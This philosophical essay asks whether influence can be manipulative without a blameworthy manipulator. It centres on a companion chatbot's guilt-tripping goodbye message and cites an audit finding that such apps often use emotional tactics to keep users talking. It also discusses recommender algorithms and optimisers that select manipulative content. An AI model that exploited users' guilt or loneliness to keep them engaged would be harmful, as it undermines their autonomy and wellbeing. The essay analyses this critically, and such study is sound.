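# Manipulative influence without a blameworthy manipulator

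## Judging an influence and blaming an agent

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe, feel or do that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. A robber with a gun coerces. A friend who lays out the reasons for seeing a doctor persuades. Somewhere between them sit the guilt trip, the sulk, the flattering half-truth and the slow campaign to make a person doubt her own memory. Not everything in that middle ground is manipulation: someone who dresses up for a job interview (the example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018)) is trying to make an impression by something other than argument, and it would be odd to call that manipulative. The word normally carries a moral criticism, and philosophers disagree about what the criticism requires. (Writers on free will use the same word for something far more drastic, the wholesale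 reprogramming of a mind by a neurosurgeon or a supernatural being. That is a different topic.)

In textbook cases of manipulation, we judge both that the influence was manipulative and that someone is to blame for it. Iago, for example, works on Othello's jealousy until Othello kills his wife. His influence is manipulative, and he is to blame for it. The two judgements occur together so often that they are easy to mistake for one. The question here is whether an influence can be manipulative, and open to criticism as such, when nobody is to blame.

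### One message, four sources

Ruth has spent the evening talking to a companion app, a chatbot that its makers sell as a friend or partner. Around eleven she types that she is leaving. The reply is "Please don't leave, I need you!" She feels guilty, as she would if a friend had said it, and stays for another forty minutes that she had meant to spend asleep. We can keep all of this fixed and vary only where the message came from.

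Suppose first that a schemer wrote the line. He works for the company, his bonus depends on minutes of use, and he chose the line because he knew lonely people would feel guilty and stay.

Or suppose the writer was a well-meaning adviser, a psychologist whose job is to protect the app's users. The best research she could find indicated that lonely people are in most danger just after they log off at night, and that a little more conversation keeps them safe. She knew the line made users feel guilty, but thought that keeping them safe justified it. The research was mistaken, through no fault of hers, and the line only harms its readers.

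Or a five-year-old said it. A staff member answers some of the chats by voice from home, using an app that turns speech into text. His daughter got hold of the headset, and the app transcribed her words. She wanted the conversation to continue, and she has learnt that adults stay when she says this.

Or an optimiser may have selected the line. A language model generates thousands of candidate replies to a goodbye, and another program tests them on users and sends the ones that keep people talking more often. Nobody wrote the line or read it before it reached Ruth, and nobody foresaw that the search would settle on an appeal to guilt. Suppose too that the staff took all the care anyone could have asked for. Real companies may well not take that much care, but the case is only interesting if this one did.

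The message is real, though slightly shortened. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular companion apps. They had the language model GPT-4o play a user who made small talk for four exchanges and then said goodbye, and they repeated this 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one of six tactics that the researchers class as emotional manipulation (their abstract gives 43%). The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics. About a fifth of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, including "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

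The researchers then tried that line on human participants. People stayed for 42 seconds on average after saying goodbye, compared with 16 seconds when the reply was a neutral farewell, and sent about four times as many messages. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but in a sample of those who kept writing, more than half answered politely. Ruth's guilt is stipulated, but guilt did not explain the extra messages in the experiment. Anger partly explained them. The researchers had not expected guilt to have this effect in a single short chat with a stranger.

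It is unclear which of the four versions the actual apps resemble. The schemer's version has an obvious motive. For an app that earns money from engagement, De Freitas remarks in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), a goodbye is "a moment that you are tempted to leverage". De Freitas and colleagues called the replies manipulative even though they leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions, from optimisation or from side effects of fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), and whether the designers know how common it is.

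### Bad, wrong and blameworthy

One could make three complaints about Ruth's evening. The first is that the influence was bad, because it worked through guilt she had no good reason to feel and made her lose sleep. The second is that someone acted wrongly. The third is that someone is blameworthy, meaning that resentment, reproach or a similar response would fit what that person did.

An influence can be bad with nobody behind it, as when weeks of grey weather make people gloomy and short with their children. Only conduct can be wrong, so wrongness requires that somebody did something or failed to do something. Blameworthiness applies to a person because of her conduct. Much of the dispute over manipulation is about which of these people mean when they call an influence manipulative. Everyone agrees that "manipulative" is a worse thing to call an influence than "gloomy weather", but it could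 mean either a special kind of badness or a kind of wrong.

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) gives the classic illustration of how equal injuries can provoke different resentment. If someone accidentally treads on another man's hand while trying to help him, it may hurt just as much as a stamp of contempt or malice, but the victim will generally resent the stamp in a way that he does not resent the accident. Likewise, Ruth has plenty to resent in the schemer and very little in the adviser, though each made her lose forty minutes.

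Strawson also notes that with rudeness and insult, the injury lies mainly or entirely in the attitude displayed. If manipulation is like an insult, the schemer did something to Ruth that the optimiser did not, and the four versions were never equally bad, even if the words and the lost sleep were alike. If manipulation is more like a trodden hand, the four versions were equally bad. The case does not settle which comparison is right.

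### Excuses, exemptions and blameless wrongdoing

Strawson sorted the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. One group, which philosophers now call excuses, includes "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized" and "They left him no alternative". An agent with an excuse is still an ordinary responsible adult from whom others may demand a degree of goodwill, but he was not responsible, or not fully, for this injury. The adviser has an excuse because she did not know that the research was mistaken.

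"He's only a child" is instead an exemption, which removes the agent, temporarily or permanently, from the people whom it makes sense to resent. What Strawson called the objective attitude replaces resentment. One may manage, treat, train or avoid such a person. One may also fear him, pity him and even love him in some ways, but, as Strawson puts it, "you cannot quarrel with him". Strawson thought that young children fit this description only partly, because they are becoming responsible, and that their parents' attitude is a compromise that keeps shifting as they grow. The five-year-old who played on Ruth's guilt might get a mild telling-off, which is only partly the reproach that an adult would get.

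Settling who escapes blame leaves open whether the adviser still acted wrongly. The usual reference here is Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which discusses "blameless wrongdoing". Parfit's example is Clare, a consequentialist, who believes that only outcomes ultimately matter. Clare saves her own child when she could have saved several strangers instead. By her own standards this is wrong, because the outcome is much worse. But she acts from love for her child, and she believes it would be wrong to rid herself of that love, since things would go worse if people were all pure do-gooders. So she holds that she acted wrongly but deserves no blame.

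Parfit concedes that people who are not consequentialists will probably deny that Clare did anything wrong, so he offers them another case. A criminal threatens to kill a man's children unless the man lets himself appear in an obscene film. The man knows that the criminal will later use the film to threaten his career and draw him into minor crimes. He ought to agree to the film, but the later crimes are still wrong. It can therefore be right to take on a disposition and wrong to act on it, which removes one reason for thinking that Clare's act must have been right because her motive was right.

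Clare is not much like the adviser, though. Clare knows the facts and judges her own act wrong, while the adviser has the facts wrong and thinks that she is doing good. A distinction from Parfit's later book *On What Matters*, which is the subject of The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not knowing everything that matters*, fits the adviser better. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that things were as the available evidence suggests, and in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that they were as the agent believes. The adviser's message was wrong in the fact-relative sense only. (Parfit had one more sense, for acts that the agent herself believes to be wrong, and that is where Clare belongs.)

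An act can also be blameworthy without being wrong on the full facts. Someone who snatches a sweet from a baby for his own amusement, not knowing that it is poisoned, saves the baby's life but still deserves criticism for his selfishness. An attempt in The Philosophers' Magazine to use only one sense of "wrong", by asking what would be wrong "given only" what the agent knew, fails because no fact makes an act wrong by itself, whatever else is the case. Our judgment of Ruth's case is the same however many senses "wrong" has. On the full facts, the adviser ought not to have done what she did, but nobody should reproach her for it.

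### An empty place

"No one is to blame" can describe the adviser, the child and the optimiser alike, and people often conflate these quite different cases. The adviser is a manipulator with an excuse, and the child is a manipulator with an exemption, or something close to one. A theory on which small children could not act manipulatively at all would be strange, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that people with certain personality disorders can also act manipulatively, even if their condition lessens the blame. Neither case is much of a problem, because in both there is someone who did the manipulating, so it makes sense to say "She manipulated Ruth, but it wasn't her fault."

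There is a limit to how innocent someone can be and still count as manipulating another person. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss an apology invented by the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which the speaker is sorry for having manipulated someone but adds "I didn't realize I was manipulating you". According to Baron, this sounds wrong because it treats manipulation as something one can do without any intention. That is why the adviser in Ruth's case knows that her line works through guilt and is mistaken only about whether it will help. If she had thought the line was mere politeness, many people would say that she never manipulated Ruth.

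With the optimiser there is no such subject to hand. "It didn't know" sounds like an excuse and "It's only a program" sounds like an exemption, but both pleas belong to someone from whom one might have expected goodwill, now or in a few years' time. The child is growing into such a person. The optimiser, as the case describes it, is not growing into anything. The company can certainly repair it or switch it off, and in doing so will take something like the objective attitude, but only as one takes it towards a boiler. (Some philosophers hold that certain AI systems do have enough of a mind to manipulate. If they are right, those systems move up to join the child or the schemer, and the puzzle remains for the simpler ones.)

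The engineer who set the program's target, or the manager who approved it, may be to blame. In practice someone often will be, though carelessness in releasing a program is a different fault from exploiting Ruth's guilt. In the version above, nobody is to blame. This leaves a "responsibility gap", a harm for which it seems someone should answer, though no one qualifies. How people should respond to such a gap is a separate question from whether the harm was manipulation.

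Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) points out that an influence can be "non-accidental" without being intentional. YouTube's recommender system, for example, keeps people watching because it optimises for engagement. The line that reached Ruth was there because lines like it make people stay, so it can't be dismissed as bad luck, like the weather, even though no schemer's intention lay behind it.

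### What the word names

Some of the disagreement about the optimiser comes from the word "manipulation", which can mean a process or its result, just as "erosion" can mean the wearing away of a cliff or its worn state. Someone who finds manipulation on an app may mean that something there works on people in a certain way, or that people come away from it in a certain condition. One could frame the whole question as whether manipulation requires an agent with a mind, as murder does, or can happen without one, as erosion does.

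Jongepier and Klenk sort existing accounts partly along this line. On outcome views, manipulation requires a certain end state, such as harm to the target or a loss of autonomy, while on process views the influence must work in a certain way, such as covertly. They also describe norm views, on which manipulation breaks a rule of proper influence or gets the target to break a rule of good thinking. Their objection to relying on outcomes alone seems right, because people can reach the same end state in many ways. Ruth might have sat up until midnight feeling guilty because she had forgotten her mother's birthday, and nobody would call that manipulation. So even a view that starts from the outcome needs to include something about how it came about.

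The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two further questions: which influences are manipulative, and why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, though doing so would answer both questions at once. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to find a bomb seems to be manipulating her, and seems right to do so. If every wrong needs a wrongdoer, the definition would also exclude the optimiser's message without any examination of the message itself. Allen Wood advises defining the word by objective facts about the influence, which can then serve as reasons for condemning it. Theories that explain the wrong by appeal to harm, autonomy or treating people as things answer the second question.

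Philosophers usually give one of three accounts of which influences are manipulative. The first is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this is too strict, since Ruth did think about whether to go, so many philosophers now prefer to say that manipulation makes people respond worse to the reasons they have. The second account treats manipulation as trickery that gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind: a false belief, say, or an emotion that does not suit the situation, such as guilt about deserting a program that cannot miss anyone. The third treats it as pressure short of coercion, which makes refusing unpleasant, for example by making someone feel like a deserter. Each account has trouble with the others' best examples, since nagging tricks nobody and a neat deception may put no pressure on anyone. Some philosophers say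 that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, and a few deny that any definition will work.

Ruth's message fits all three fairly well, at least in their looser forms. The optimiser's case is hard because definitions of manipulation often include a word that implies intent. Jason Hanna writes of the "intentional use" of nonrational means, and Robert Noggle, in an early version of the trickery account, of an "attempt" to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short. With those words included, the optimiser's message is not manipulation, but it may well be without them, even though Ruth loses the same amount of sleep either way.

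There are four main views on that choice. On the agent-centred view, manipulation requires a particular state of mind in the manipulator. On the process view, manipulation is a kind of influencing process, and an influence can be of that kind whatever the influencer's state of mind. On the target-centred view, whether Ruth was manipulated depends on the attitudes she ends up with and how she came to hold them. On the structural view, institutions, markets and platforms can manipulate people in ways that would not show in any single exchange, including Ruth's.

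## The view that manipulation requires a manipulator with a mind

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) writes that if there is a dominant view of manipulation between people, it is that one person manipulates another only by intentionally bypassing or subverting her reason. Gorin disagrees that manipulation must bypass or subvert reason, because a manipulator can also work through good reasoning, but he agrees that it must be intentional. In a later definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". Under that definition, the schemer manipulated Ruth but the optimiser did not, because only the schemer acted deliberately.

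Philosophers who hold this view disagree about how much has to be in the manipulator's mind, and a lot turns on their answers.

### Plans, concealment and recklessness

On Massimo Renzo's account, manipulating people means intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. They fall short if they fail to do what they have reason to do, or do it for the wrong reason. So a manipulator needs a fairly elaborate plan that includes making the other person respond poorly to reasons.

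Ordinary manipulators may not have such plans. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. He wants them to eat salad. Their taking it without thinking is at most a side effect he accepts, and he would presumably be just as pleased if they took it for excellent reasons. Klenk is arguing against Noggle's early trickery account, but the example is a problem for any definition that requires the manipulator to aim at a failure of reasoning. One possible reply is that people intend their means as well as their ends, and that the manager's means is the pupils' inattention. The same reply applies to the schemer, who needs Ruth's guilt even if all he wants is her minutes.

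In *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions that the manipulator intends to be hidden. Their example is a martini lover who ought not to drink. Some friends parade fine martinis in front of her. She can see what they are doing and take it into account, so whatever she decides, the decision is hers. Other friends know that she worries about her weight, and post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink, which she agrees is the better choice, but these friends have manipulated her, because she didn't know that their plan was shaping her decision.

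It follows that an open guilt trip is not manipulation, and Susser and colleagues accept this. "Please don't leave, I need you!" seems as open as a guilt trip can be. But they also count an influence as hidden when people can see it and are wrong about its purpose. Suppose the graphic health warnings on cigarette packets were there because the alcohol lobby had bribed officials, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. Smokers who saw the warnings would still be right to feel manipulated. Ruth saw the plea, but in the schemer's version she could not see his bonus, so he probably did manipulate her. In the optimiser's version there was also a lot she couldn't see, but none of it was anyone's purpose.

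Marcia Baron requires less of the manipulator, which makes her version harder to attack. Her 2014 chapter describes the *mens rea* of manipulation, the "guilty mind" of criminal law, as "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator intends to get another person to do what he wants, and he is reckless because he pursues that aim with too little concern for her as someone who makes up her own mind. He need not want to deceive her or impair her reasoning.

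Manipulators need not know that they have the aim, either. This is consistent with her doubts about the apology "I didn't realize I was manipulating you", because the person apologising may be telling the truth about what they realised and still have been trying to manipulate.

Lawyers usually call someone reckless who sees a risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if she ought to have seen it and didn't. A manipulator who doesn't know what she is doing seems negligent. Klenk defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the manipulator doesn't choose her method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. He wants philosophers to focus less on what manipulators intend and more on what they fail to do. Accepting this may mean giving up the agent-centred view altogether, since a thing without a mind also doesn't care whether it reveals any reasons.

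An earlier paper by Baron, from 2003, suggests why the manipulator's mind seemed the right place to look for what makes influence manipulative. Trickery and pressure have little in common as methods, but Baron treated both as expressions of manipulativeness, which she understood as a vice in Aristotle's sense, that of going too far in steering other people. (Someone with the opposite vice keeps helpful advice to herself, or lets a drunk guest drive home.) But this vice seems to cover a good deal besides manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, coercion also goes too far. So does pressing good arguments on someone who has every right to decide for herself and has asked to be left alone.

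### What the manipulator's mind explains

Suppose the app makes no plea when Ruth logs off, but on her way to bed she hears an old song on the radio about a friend left alone. She feels guilty and goes back to the app for forty minutes. The song has the same effect on her as the message did, yet nobody would say that the song manipulated her. The natural explanation is that nobody was trying to get her to do anything. If manipulation did not require an intention, it would be hard to say how it differs from an accident like this.

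Susser and colleagues add that people know and accept that unseen causes shape their experience, but don't expect other people to meddle secretly with their decisions. They ought to be able to assume that they are not victims of Descartes's evil demon or living on the set of *The Truman Show* (a film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme). So an influence hidden by nature or accident would probably leave their sense of authorship over their decisions intact, while hidden meddling would not.

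Both points work well against the radio but less well against the optimiser, because its plea was no accident. Baron and Renzo look for an intention, whereas Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation*, a discussion of Klenk's views, focuses on function, which a website's design can have even if nobody intended the results. Ruth presumably expected neither a schemer nor a search through thousands of candidate goodbyes. If what matters is that people can rely on their usual assumptions, a machine can undermine those too.

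Intention can also change the moral character of an act that otherwise looks the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, a passenger on an underground train so crowded that everyone bumps into everyone. Jones uses the crush to bump a rival out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for a job interview. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse Jones, just as the fact that people are always under some non-rational influence doesn't excuse a manipulator. But the example supports the agent-centred view less than it might seem to, because Jones's bump would still have been a bump without the intention that made it wrong. Perhaps manipulation, too, would still be manipulation without the intention that makes it wrong.

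The way people talk about manipulation offers evidence on both sides. Allen Wood compares manipulating a person to steering a car that is already moving, which implies a driver, and people describe manipulators as puppet masters. But people also readily call software manipulative before they know whether anyone intended it to be, as De Freitas and colleagues did with the companion apps. A defender of the agent-centred view can put this down to loose talk, like calling the sea cruel. A survey might not settle the matter, since Jongepier and Klenk doubt how much laypeople's intuitions can show, especially if manipulation turns out to be a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp.

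A better argument starts from how it feels to discover that you have been manipulated. Susser and colleagues write that a coerced person feels used, while a manipulated person feels "played". Both words imply that somebody did it. Renzo similarly explains the wrong of manipulation by saying that the manipulator turns a person's own agency to his ends. If Ruth learns about the schemer, she learns how another person regarded her, and this may hurt more than the lost sleep. She can't make the same discovery about the optimiser, because it has no attitude towards her.

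Jongepier and Klenk write in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* that many people feel disappointed or angry when a human being has manipulated them, while the typical response online is confusion, powerlessness or fatigue ("ah, another scandal"). Online, it is also often hard to say who did the manipulating, if the question makes sense at all. This contrast fits the argument, since it is roughly what one would expect if there were nobody to be angry with. But people may also respond weakly because they don't know where to look for a manipulator. And in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, some people were angry enough with a chatbot to keep sending it messages.

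The feeling also depends on what the target believes. Ruth would feel played if she wrongly thought a schemer had written the optimiser's line, and she would not feel played if a schemer had written it without her knowing. So the argument shows that people care a great deal whether a mind was behind an influence. They might care because manipulation requires one, or because being manipulated by a person is worse than being manipulated by anything else.

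Philosophers of free will have a parallel dispute about manipulation that reprogrammes a person's whole mind. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) examines theories on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. One question for such theories is whether it matters if the same changes are made by a scheming neurosurgeon or, by chance, by a brain tumour. The patient seems no more in control of herself with the tumour. Ruth's optimiser selects what works, as the surgeon does, but like the tumour it wants nothing from her.

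### Joan's presents, and other manipulation without blame

Kate Manne's example, also from 2014, is a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. As Manne tells the story, the presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, yet Joan seems to have no conscious intention of making anybody feel guilty. If both can be true, manipulation does not require a conscious plan, and the definitions given by Renzo and by Susser and colleagues are too strong unless they allow for plans that the planner doesn't know about. Baron's account fits the example without that allowance.

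Manne goes further and suggests that people can behave manipulatively "despite consciously intending not to". For example, a father might resolve not to make his daughter feel bad about spending Christmas elsewhere, then sincerely tell her on the phone that she mustn't worry about him and that he'll just heat up some soup.

A stricter philosopher can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. Her relatives would probably disagree, and they could point out that she gives presents to the people who neglect her and would presumably give bigger ones if they visited even less. But if a pattern of behaviour can show that someone has an aim, whatever she would report, then the optimiser's pattern could show that it has one too, which is a problem for the agent-centred view. The best answer is probably that Joan's pattern is a sign of something further, such as hurt feelings and a wish for company, and that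 nothing of the kind lies behind the optimiser's. That answer suits a simple search program, but it would be harder to give about a system that kept track of what Ruth wanted and chose its words accordingly.

Whether Joan is to blame depends on whether she could have realised what she was doing. A little honesty with herself might have shown her, in which case "I didn't realise" is a poor excuse. But she may have had no real chance of seeing it. Then she still manipulated her relatives, though nobody should reproach her for it.

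Small children are a clearer case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they often manipulate people because nothing else gets them what they want as effectively. A very young child cannot have the plan that Renzo describes, since she hardly has the idea of responding to reasons. The five-year-old with the headset did have the aim that Baron describes, because she wanted Ruth to stay. She was reckless only in the sense that she showed no concern for Ruth's right to make up her own mind, a concern that five-year-olds have barely begun to develop. Baron's account covers her only if "reckless" means lacking this concern, whether or not the agent is at fault for lacking it. If the word implied fault, every manipulator would be at fault for something, and the child would not count as a manipulator.

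Some adults raise the same difficulty. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, writes that manipulation by some patients with personality disorders is "consistent and frequent" and part of the disorder itself. When manipulation is a habit, it is hard to say how much intention lies behind any one instance. Bowers also offers a different reading, that manipulation is a normal response to being locked up, a "low-key way of fighting back". A prisoner who fights back this way may know exactly what he is doing and need no excuse, because he may be justified. Patricia Greenspan reports a similar argument about women in a world where they cannot act openly to achieve their ends. Baron thinks that there is always a presumption against manipulation but that other considerations sometimes defeat or outweigh it.

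On the agent-centred view, then, the adviser, the child and Joan can all manipulate someone without being blameworthy. But its holders can't say that Ruth was manipulated when there was no mind behind the message.

### Manipulation, loosely speaking

People who hold this view have to account for machines. They can insist that nothing an optimiser does is manipulation, but many people will find that unappealing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Some philosophers have therefore looked for a less absolute answer.

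A softer answer is that machines manipulate in a looser sense. In Jongepier and Klenk's edited book, Jessica Pepp and colleagues consider talking as if machines could manipulate us, even if they don't literally do so. They also discuss asking what purpose the concept of manipulation serves, since the answer might be a reason to change the concept. In the same book, Sven Nyholm reserves the word "manipulation" for what humans do and says that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influences.

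Another option is to trace the manipulation back to the designer and apply a lower standard, so that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent it. This would cover many real products, but not the optimiser in Ruth's case, whose makers took all reasonable care. Oddly, it would also mean that if two companies ran the same program and it sent the same plea to two equally lonely people, only the careless company's program would be manipulative.

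Someone who has to decide what to do about a companion app may think that the difference between manipulation and "manipulation-like" influence doesn't matter to the decision. If the optimiser's plea keeps people up at night in the same way as the schemer's, there is the same reason to remove it or warn people about it. Anne Barnhill has argued that for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and asking whether it is a problem. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose.

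But Ruth's case makes the concession look bigger than it is, because the message harmed her. A fitness app's optimiser might select the message "I waited for you all day" because it gets people out for a run. Users feel guilty, go running and become healthier. If a human trainer worked on her clients like this, most people would see something wrong with it even though the clients benefited. On the agent-centred view, the complaint is at least partly about how she treated them. The app has no attitude towards its users, so it is unclear whether any complaint remains.

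If the fitness app's influence isn't objectionable, then "manipulation-like" marks a real difference from manipulation. If it is objectionable, perhaps because the runners are acting on guilt that makes no sense, then that objection doesn't depend on a mind, and it was presumably part of what was wrong with the trainer's influence as well. Nyholm's phrase is compatible with either answer. An agent-centred philosopher who uses it still has to say which features of manipulation the machine's influence shares, and whether they include the objectionable ones.

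The difference could also matter to rule-makers. A ban on "manipulation", read strictly, would prohibit the schemer's message but allow the optimiser's identical one.

### Intention as one feature among several

All of this assumes that an influence either is manipulation or isn't. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) complains that philosophers still lack a wide theory of manipulation. His own theory does without a strict definition. He agrees with Felicia Ackerman (1995) that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. He treats it as a cluster concept, so cases count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble the clearest examples.

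Cohen says the cluster is united by a metaphor he calls "mechanification", the idea of operating someone as if she were a mechanism. The metaphor fits an influence better the more of certain features it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists these as being intended to influence the person in this mechanical way, getting into her head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, not being transparent, having effects she doesn't want, and departing from what one would expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees, and there is no sharp line where manipulation stops.

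The schemer's message has all of these features, or nearly all. The optimiser's message lacks the intention, but it still influenced Ruth through her loneliness, by a method she couldn't see, and kept her from sleep she wanted. Whether it was unexpected depends on what people expect from companion apps. A man who dresses up for a job interview has a mind and is certainly trying to make an impression, but everyone knows what the suit is for, and it exploits very little. On Cohen's account, the optimiser's message could easily be more manipulative than the suit.

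The more heavily intention counts, the closer this comes to the agent-centred view. If intention outweighs the other features, influence without a mind will always be a marginal case, and Cohen's verdict will be hard to distinguish from Nyholm's. The metaphor of operating a mechanism does not itself favour the agent-centred view, since something without intentions can operate a mechanism, as a thermostat operates a boiler.

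On Cohen's account, the optimiser can manipulate Ruth without any mind behind it, but calling its message manipulative is not much of a criticism. Cohen thinks that manipulation is "not even typically bad", and that it seems bad only because the most extreme examples are bad. He counts it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can go more smoothly, and he thinks that people could hardly get along without doing such things.

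## The view that manipulation is a kind of process

Cohen treats intention as one feature of manipulation among several, but Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaves out the influencer's intentions. On her definition, manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions and makes the person fall short of the ideals for those states, in ways that are typically not in the person's self-interest or probably aren't on this occasion.

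The ideals are those of the trickery account, which include attending to what matters for the choice at hand. Ruth's guilt fell short of them and she lost sleep over it, so the optimiser's message manipulated her just as the schemer's did. The fitness app's "I waited for you all day" probably counts as manipulation too, even though its users end up healthier. Barnhill requires only that falling short in this way is typically not in a person's interest, and feeling guilty towards things that cannot mind typically isn't.

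Allen Wood gave a similar definition, also in 2014. In his view, manipulation influences people's choices by getting around or subverting their rational decision-making, and it disrupts the ways of choosing that they would endorse if they thought clearly about it. Wood, too, leaves the influencer's mind out of the definition, so he can apply the word to advertising and even to markets.

Definitions like these need a standard that doesn't depend on the influencer's opinion. In an example of Barnhill's that Klenk borrows, Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that she will make her parents sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike believes she ought to feel extremely guilty. Some philosophers hold that a manipulator tries to induce a state that he regards as faulty, so they would have to say that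 Mike doesn't manipulate Janice. Others, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the state really is faulty, and on that test Mike manipulates Janice if her guilt is out of proportion. Barnhill suspects that we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. Anyone who wants to apply it to an optimiser has to use Hanna's test, because the optimiser has no opinion about how much guilt is too much.

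### The mud and the lookalike

Suppose Jane sees a streak of mud and mistakes it for a crack. The mud has influenced Jane by giving her a false belief, and false beliefs about cracks are not usually in a person's interest. Taken literally, Barnhill's definition implies that the mud has manipulated her.

The same problem arises when the influence comes from a person, so it isn't enough to reply that Barnhill was writing about people and that mud doesn't "influence" anybody in her sense. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, describes Daniel, who is three months sober and has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he is suddenly desperate to get drunk and relive the early days of the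 relationship. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but has plainly not manipulated him.

Requiring manipulation to be something a person does, rather than how a person looks, doesn't help. If the stranger had laughed at a friend's joke, and the laugh had reminded Daniel of his former partner's, the laugh would be something the stranger did, but it still wouldn't be manipulation. Pepp and her colleagues think that cases like Daniel's explain why so few philosophers have tried to explain manipulation without appealing to intentions. Requiring an intention would exclude the mud and the stranger, but unfortunately it would also exclude the optimiser.

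In their 2022 chapter *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson therefore replace the intention with a condition about why the influence is there. As Cardiff University gives their view, a feature or a piece of behaviour counts as manipulation only if it meets two requirements:

1. It tends to change what people do by bypassing their rational decision-making.
2. Its presence is "partly explained by its tendency to have this kind of influence".

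The second requirement, the selection condition, is compatible with other accounts of the process. Someone who accepts Barnhill's account could keep its ideals and add that the influence must be there partly because it tends to make people fall short of them.

The mud fails the selection condition because it would have been there whether or not people took it for a crack. The stranger's face fails it too, since its effect on people like Daniel had nothing to do with why he saw it. But small changes to the stories would make both meet the condition. Suppose a buyer smears mud on a wall, hoping the seller will take it for a crack and lower the price. Then the mud is there because it tends to mislead. Or suppose a dating app has found that Daniel lingers over faces like his former partner's, and fills his screen with them. He might see the same face he saw at dinner, but now its effect on him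 is part of the reason he sees it.

Pepp and colleagues also imagine an engineer at Instagram who wants an algorithm to recommend videos and advertisements that interest users. The algorithm measures interest in a video by how long people watch it, and interest in an advertisement by how many people click on it. After some training, it shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos that call for insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos. Others find them repulsive but can't look away, and perhaps buy a gun out of fear. The engineer expected none of this and was not trying to manipulate anyone. But the algorithm shows these videos partly because they get people to watch more of them than they would rationally have chosen to. Pepp and colleagues conclude that the algorithm itself is the manipulator.

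The selection condition also provides a reply to an argument for the agent-centred view. If the old song on the radio doesn't manipulate Ruth and the schemer's line does, the natural explanation was that only the schemer was trying to get her to do something. The selection condition offers another explanation, that the radio station didn't play the song for its tendency to send people back to their companion apps. This explanation groups the optimiser's line with the schemer's. It also fits the case of the five-year-old, who says "Please don't leave" because she has learnt that it makes adults stay, and who doesn't need a plan about anybody's reasons. It may fit Joan's case as well, if she would have given up on the extravagant presents long ago had they never made her relatives squirm.

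### A false countdown

Suppose a shop's website has two messages for the same kettle. One is plain, and the other has a clock that counts down from ten minutes, although the offer doesn't change when it reaches zero. Nobody at the shop meant to hurry customers. The clock is left over from an old sale, and a programming error attached it to the new message. A program shows each message 10,000 times. The plain one gets 200 clicks and the one with the false countdown gets 260, so the program then shows only the second.

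The countdown is on the screen because of those 60 extra clicks. Suppose they came from people who believed they were about to miss the offer. Then the countdown influences people by giving them a false belief, and its tendency to do so helps explain why customers still see it. Although no one at the shop intended any of this, the countdown meets both requirements, at least if we describe the process in Barnhill's terms.

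A second shop has the same two messages and the same slip, but its program shows them at random and does not adjust to the clicks. The false countdown works just as well there, hurrying about 60 people per 10,000 showings into a click they would not otherwise have made. But if it had put customers off and got only 140 clicks, the second shop would have kept showing it just as often, whereas the first would have dropped it. So the clock's effect on people does not explain why it is on the second shop's website. By the selection condition, the first shop's program manipulates its customers and the second shop's does not. The second shop's misleading clock is still a mistake that someone ought to fix.

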